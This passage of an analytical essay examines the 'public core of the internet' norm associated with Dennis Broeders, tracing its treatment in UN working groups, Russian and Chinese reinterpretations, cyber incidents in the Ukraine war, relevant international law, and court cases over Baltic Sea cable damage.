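The GGE kept more of the original idea. Since 13(f) is a prohibition, a state that accepts the internet's essential infrastructure as critical also accepts that it should not intentionally damage that infrastructure, at least where international law already forbids the damage. In his 2021 article, written before the GGE finished, Broeders correctly predicted that its report would be more precise than the OEWG's. The Global Commission went too far when it wrote that both reports called on states to "abstain" from activities that could interfere with the internet's general availability and integrity, because the OEWG's sentence about the internet contains no such call.

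### States as guarantors

Governments disagree about who should "ensure" that the internet works. On 9 September 2021 Russia submitted a paper to an ITU working group on the risks of how the internet is run. The paper used the term "public core", which the UN groups had just avoided. Russia argued that the internet was undergoing "uncontrolled militarization" and that cybercriminals were becoming much stronger, and concluded that "it is the states that must act as guarantors" of the core's stability and integrity. According to Broeders and Sukumar, Russia proposed a treaty that would transfer the administration of critical internet resources from the current multistakeholder bodies to governments.

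This was consistent with what Russia had said in the OEWG. The Russian Federation (2020) called Lauber's first draft "negotiable" and a good foundation for consensus. But it complained, in a passage the ICANN note quotes, that the draft "artificially exaggerated" the importance of the multistakeholder approach and ignored weak regulation and growing monopoly in the private sector.

The Russian case has some merit. ICANN is subject to the laws of California and the United States, as Broeders and Sukumar acknowledge, and a government on bad terms with Washington has reason to want a different arrangement. The fact that the core is a global public good also doesn't mean that private organisations should run it. Still, Broeders proposed the norm because he thought governments were interfering too much, and a treaty that put them in charge would give them more opportunities to interfere.

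It is less clear from China's 2020 comments how it would interpret the norm. In a separate proposal to the OEWG, under the heading of state sovereignty, China asked states not to use digital technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs or to undermine their "political, economic and social stability". This would protect the state and its political order rather than the network. In a 2022 study quoted by Broeders and Sukumar, Courtney Fung found that Chinese scholars had reinterpreted the public core in a similar way, "moving the norm beyond its infrastructure security to a state security goal". What scholars write is not necessarily government policy, though the official proposal has a similar emphasis.

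The Global Commission replied to Russia on 22 September 2021. The commissioners insisted that their norm was mainly one of restraint, concerned with malicious conduct and not with who manages the internet. They also disputed Russia's account of the threat, writing that in the "vast majority" of past cases to which the norm might apply, the suspects were organisations backed by or affiliated with states. The only likely exception, they wrote, was the 2016 attack on Dyn. The other cases they named were the DNSpionage campaign of 2018, an attack on the infrastructure operator Netnod that began the same year, and the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites.

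Four named cases are weak evidence for a claim about the vast majority. But if the claim is even roughly right, Russia's plan would entrust the public core to the actors who have done the most to endanger it.

The commissioners had less basis for writing that the norm also supports the multistakeholder model, because the norm's single sentence does not mention who should run the core. They relied on their definition of the core, which includes the existing processes for setting and maintaining technical standards. A government can therefore quote the norm in full and still propose to replace those who run the internet, and the commissioners complained that some recent proposals did much the same. In a footnote, they also acknowledged Broeders's 2015 report as one of the works that informed the norm, which they had not done in 2017.

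### The UN record since 2021

A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) does not contain the term "public core". The phrase "general availability or integrity of the Internet" appears only in the section on threats, where states also warned that attacks on undersea cables and satellite networks could affect the internet "in large areas of the globe".

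They did not repeat the 2021 commitment in the section on norms, but they reaffirmed both groups' 2021 reports, so the earlier commitments still stand. But they also restated that each state decides which infrastructure is critical, and that the norms are not meant to prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law".

The Global Mechanism, a permanent forum open to all UN members, has since replaced the OEWG and held its first substantive plenary in New York on 20-24 July 2026. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used AI tools to draft its summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), and then checked it. According to the summary, delegations raised the risk of disruption to subsea cables, orbital infrastructure and data centres, so they discussed part of the norm's substance, again as a threat. The passage on critical infrastructure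 does not contain "public core" or "general availability", but the summary is selective and individual delegations may have used either term. The Netherlands and Malaysia now jointly lead one of the forum's two working groups, on the capacities states need to protect critical infrastructure, which gives the Dutch an obvious place to raise the norm again.

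## Does the norm hold, and how does Broeders judge it?

In a footnote to *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, his 2021 article on the UN talks, Broeders wrote that state behaviour "determines whether something is truly a norm among states". By that standard, UN reports and declarations do little on their own to show that a norm exists. Governments can repeat a norm without agreeing on its meaning, and even when they agree, they may not act on it. They may also act on it without any legal duty to do so.

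Broeders covers this most fully in *Core concerns*, his 2024 article with Sukumar. The Dutch foreign ministry, which promotes the norm, funded both this article and the 2021 one, so it paid for much of the research into whether the norm works. The findings are not flattering to the ministry, but funding can also influence which questions researchers ask.

### Wide support, loose agreement

Governments do repeat the norm. When Broeders and Sukumar wrote, 81 states had endorsed the Paris Call, more than 65 had signed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, and every UN member had accepted the substitute wording of 2021.

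These signatures show less agreement than they seem to. South Korea signed the declaration, yet its government had not actively engaged with the concept of a public core, according to *Protecting the Public Core of the Internet* (2024), a volume Broeders edited with Sukumar and two Korean scholars. In the introduction, the four editors write that a common understanding of the norm is "not a done deal". They also acknowledge that Dutch and Korean intelligence agencies would not want to limit their ability to watch global networks. They explain that the Netherlands could still campaign for the norm partly because later versions of it leave some room for intelligence work. Some other countries still found the norm too constraining.

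Russia and China read the norm as support for state control, and Broeders and Sukumar warn against this "Trojan horse". But the norm's supporters have not settled its meaning either. The Global Commission's text forbids only intentional and substantial damage, whereas Broeders and Sukumar write that the norm rules out substantial damage with "intended or unintended" effects across borders. These versions are compatible if an attacker must intend to damage the core but need not intend the damage to spread abroad. The commission's text does not settle this point, which matters for the war in Ukraine.

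### What happened in Ukraine

Early in the war, a Russian operation disabled part of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and condemned the effects in other European countries. If KA-SAT belongs to the public core, this looks like intended damage with unintended effects abroad. Whether it belongs is debatable, because the Global Commission's long list of components would probably include it, but Broeders's own minimum of TCP/IP, DNS and routing would not.

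Russia also manipulated BGP to route traffic meant for occupied areas such as Crimea and Kherson through Russian networks. Actors in both countries flooded DNS services with junk traffic, exploiting protocols designed for speed. After Western sanctions, Russia set up its own website certificate authority, and many observers suspected that it would use the certificates to intercept encrypted connections.

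After Russia invaded, Ukraine's government made the most direct request to interfere with the core. It asked ICANN to revoke Russian domains such as .ru and to shut down the DNS root servers in Russia. On 2 March 2022 it also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw all its Russian members' internet addresses. ICANN refused because it expected "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the internet. RIPE NCC replied on 10 March that it had no mandate to do this alone, and that using address registrations to enforce political outcomes would have serious consequences outside Russia too. Central Asian countries, for example, depend heavily on Russia for routing.

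The refusals protected the core, but they are weak evidence that states follow the norm, since neither organisation is a government. They are better evidence for multistakeholder governance, because a body run by governments might have found it harder to refuse.

The sanctions are better evidence about states. The G7 and the European Union both wrote exemptions for internet access into their measures against Russia. Broeders and Sukumar call these choices significant but do not show that the norm prompted them. They also think a change in the political climate could undo the exemptions more easily than it could undo a legal restraint. Even with these exemptions, several internet exchanges disconnected major Russian providers, some because of sanctions and some on their own moral judgment.

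In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world. Broeders and Sukumar cite a 2023 workshop report suggesting that Russia now keeps its data-wiping software from crossing borders, another sign of restraint. A government following the norm would do this, but so would one that feared escalation.

### Restraint or resilience?

The war did not cause widespread or lasting internet outages. Broeders and Sukumar mostly credit the internet's resilience, its ability to keep working when parts of it fail. Cloudflare, a large provider of DNS services, attributed Ukraine's resilience to its many links with foreign networks and its unusually high number of exchanges. The internet had shown similar resilience in 2013, when attackers flooded four major exchanges in a dispute involving the anti-spam group Spamhaus. Traffic slowed around the world, but networks rerouted it.

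In these cases somebody did attack and the internet coped, so they are not examples of restraint. But resilience may not fully explain why there has been no catastrophe. In the 2021 article, Broeders reports that a determined attack through BGP or DNS could do much more damage than anyone had yet seen. If that is right, capable states have held back. Self-interest could explain that, because they rely on the same network, and a government that spies on internet traffic needs it to keep flowing. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the norm holds.

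Broeders and Sukumar are more worried about the next war. A country with fewer connections than Ukraine might not cope as well, and if governments don't object to these attacks, other states may conclude that such attacks are acceptable.

### The law, rule by rule

Under international law, the legality of a cyber operation depends mostly on its effects inside a state's territory. Broeders and Sukumar conclude that an attack on the public core is unlawful only if it breaks one of several older rules, none of which was written with the internet in mind.

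The UN Charter forbids the *use of force* between states. A cyber operation can count as force if its consequences are serious enough, for instance if it causes a DNS failure that leads to deaths or widespread destruction of property. No attack on the core has yet had such results. Broeders and Sukumar think the risk is growing as hospitals, transport and industrial controls come to depend on DNS.

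*Non-intervention* is a wider rule with two conditions. The operation must concern a state's *domaine réservé*, the matters that each state may decide freely, and it must involve coercion. Running the global internet is not a matter for any one state alone, so an attack on a DNS server abroad does not clearly meet the first condition. This is a problem for Broeders's original argument, because the more convincingly he shows that the core is a global public good, the harder it becomes for any one country to claim that an attack on the core interferes in that country's own affairs.

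The two authors give an example in which the rule would probably apply. Country Y lets its citizens abroad vote online. Country X announces false routes, so that traffic meant for the voting system passes through X's networks. Elections belong to the *domaine réservé*. The authors argue that the hijack is also coercive, because X could foresee the disruption and because Y could no longer be sure that nobody had tampered with the votes. Even in this example, the law protects the election rather than the route, so Y would have a much weaker case if X diverted an online shop's traffic by the same method. Governments disagree about what counts as coercion, and some would find it only if the operation influenced the outcome of the vote.

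Several governments accept that the duty of *due diligence*, which Broeders raised in his reply to the sovereignty objection, applies in cyberspace. The United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand dispute this, and Australia and Canada want to decide case by case. Broeders and Sukumar also warn that enforcing the duty could strengthen national claims to parts of the core, because the duty follows from a state's control over what is in its territory.

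Some lawyers are more optimistic. *Protecting the Internet with international law* argues that existing law can effectively protect DNS and the internet's backbone networks, mainly through due diligence and the rules on state responsibility. But the United States and the United Kingdom do not recognise due diligence as a duty, so it will do little to restrain them.

An obligation owed to all states, which lawyers call *erga omnes*, would suit a global public good best. Every state would have a legal interest in it, so any state could object to a breach, even if it suffered no damage itself. Such an obligation could also be stricter than the Global Commission's norm, since in the law of state responsibility a lack of bad intent does not excuse a wrongful act. Broeders and Sukumar think it would be hard to claim that this obligation exists yet. But they see the norm's wide acceptance as a sign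 of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires something of them, which can help create customary law if practice follows. This seems generous, because UN members have consistently called these norms voluntary.

*Countermeasures* are normally unlawful steps that an injured state may take against the wrongdoer, provided they are temporary and proportionate. Broeders and Sukumar believe these could include cutting the offending country off from internet exchanges or DNS servers. The law might therefore permit what the norm is meant to discourage, and they ask governments to consider the internet's general availability before retaliating in this way.

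In wartime, the *law of armed conflict* protects civilian objects and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether a protocol such as BGP is an "object". If it is not, the law protects only the civilian systems that depend on it. Cables and routers are objects, but armies and civilians share them, so some lawyers consider it impractical to ban attacks on them. Broeders and Sukumar want governments to declare how they interpret these rules.

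### From a viable path to a political norm

Broeders and Sukumar conclude that the norm's value so far is "political, but not legal". The norm could become law through what states do, including agreements between a few of them to protect the core together. They still want governments to state it explicitly. They write that a stated norm does not prevent a violation but gives others "the language to condemn that violation".

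Broeders sounded more hopeful three years earlier. In the 2021 article, he saw a "viable path" for the issue at the UN and thought the OEWG's report might speed up progress in the GGE. The GGE's report proved him right, but he was assessing whether diplomats could agree on a text. By 2024, he and Sukumar were assessing whether the text restrains anyone. The tone is gloomier partly because that question is harder and partly because of the war.

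Broeders, de Busser and colleagues published *Revisiting past cyber operations in light of new cyber norms* between the two, in 2022. They considered how governments would respond to a repeat of five operations that states had allegedly carried out between 2010 and 2017, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya. They expected governments to now publicly name the culprit in most of the five cases, and to be more likely to call the most damaging ones violations of law or norms. But they found the norms still too vague to serve as "lines in the sand".

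Broeders's latest published judgment appears to be in the November 2024 introduction. An open-access edition of his book, dated 2025, has the same title as the 2015 original.

### Broken cables in the Baltic

Since October 2023, ships dragging their anchors have repeatedly damaged cables in the Baltic Sea, and three of these cases have led to court proceedings. The Global Commission's definition of the public core includes cables.

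In October 2023, the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, damaged a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia. Soon afterwards, Broeders and Sukumar cited sources in Helsinki who blamed Russian actors. Finnish investigators traced the damage to the ship, and Hong Kong later charged its Chinese captain, who pleaded not guilty. According to *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026), prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge on 18 November 2026, reportedly because they could not find key witnesses. The captain admitted two breaches of shipping rules and was fined about 500 dollars. No court has ruled on whether the damage was deliberate.

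On 25 December 2024, the Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker *Eagle S* damaged five power and telecommunications cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone. Finland has economic rights in this zone, which lies beyond its territorial sea, but foreign ships may sail there freely. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three officers. Johannes Ipsen explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) that the court regarded the damage as an "incident of navigation", which only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries may prosecute under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

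The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned this on 27 August 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* that the judges accepted that the anchor may first have dropped by accident. But when the Finnish authorities called, the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secure. The ship then sailed on for more than three hours and cut four more cables, which the court did not consider an accident. The court ruled only on Finland's right to hold a trial, not on the officers' guilt, and the three men had already left the country.

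In the third case, the court found intent. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged its anchor chain for about 130 kilometres along the bottom of the Gulf of Finland. It crossed nine power and telecommunications cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the telecommunications cables. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg. The crew had lowered it in Russian waters. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the court convicted the Russian captain and the Azerbaijani boatswain of aggravated sabotage, and sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both had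 denied wrongdoing.

Martin reported in August, before the *Fitburg* verdict, that officials in several countries around the North and Baltic seas were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The conviction of two sailors contradicts the accident explanation for that one ship, but it does not show whether a government gave them orders.

Even the *Fitburg* case fits the norm only partly. The Global Commission's version applies to sailors as well as states, and the court found intent. But damage to two cables in a well-connected region may not substantially damage the internet's general availability. A government that accused Russia of knowingly allowing the damage would need evidence that Russian officials knew about it.

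No government appears to have publicly invoked the public core norm over any of these cases. Finland relied on its criminal code and the law of the sea, and its courts claimed jurisdiction because the damage had effects in Finland. This supports Broeders and Sukumar's view that the law responds to effects on a state's territory. Finland could also send armed officers to board a tanker, which it could not do in response to a false BGP announcement. This fits the point Paul Ducheine and Peter Pijpers make in the volume Broeders co-edited, that national and international law protect hardware better than protocols.

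### Are voluntary norms too vague to matter?

In a December 2025 paper for the think tank Interface, Sven Herpig argues that existing ideas of responsible behaviour in cyberspace are not concrete enough to guide states. He proposes seven "red flags" that mark a state-backed operation as irresponsible, including physical injury, interference with political processes and loss of operational control. The criticism applies well to the public core norm, because its supporters have not settled how much damage counts as substantial or whose intentions matter. His flag for loss of control would also cover an operation like NotPetya without requiring proof that the attacker wanted it to spread.

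However, more precise wording would not solve the problem of compliance. In *A UN Effect?*, a study of how the EU carries out the UN norms, Pawlak (2026) points out that agreeing on norms does not by itself improve security and that their effect depends mainly on what governments do with them. Herpig's red flags would have the same problem.

Broeders and Sukumar give the best reply to the critics, which is that a norm helps governments condemn what they cannot prevent. The findings of Broeders and colleagues on public attribution lend this reply some support. The silence over the Baltic cables does not count heavily against it, because nobody has publicly proved that a state was responsible. Viasat is a harder case. Blinken blamed Russia and objected to the damage in other countries, the kind of harm the norm is about, but he did not mention the norm in the words Broeders and Sukumar quote.
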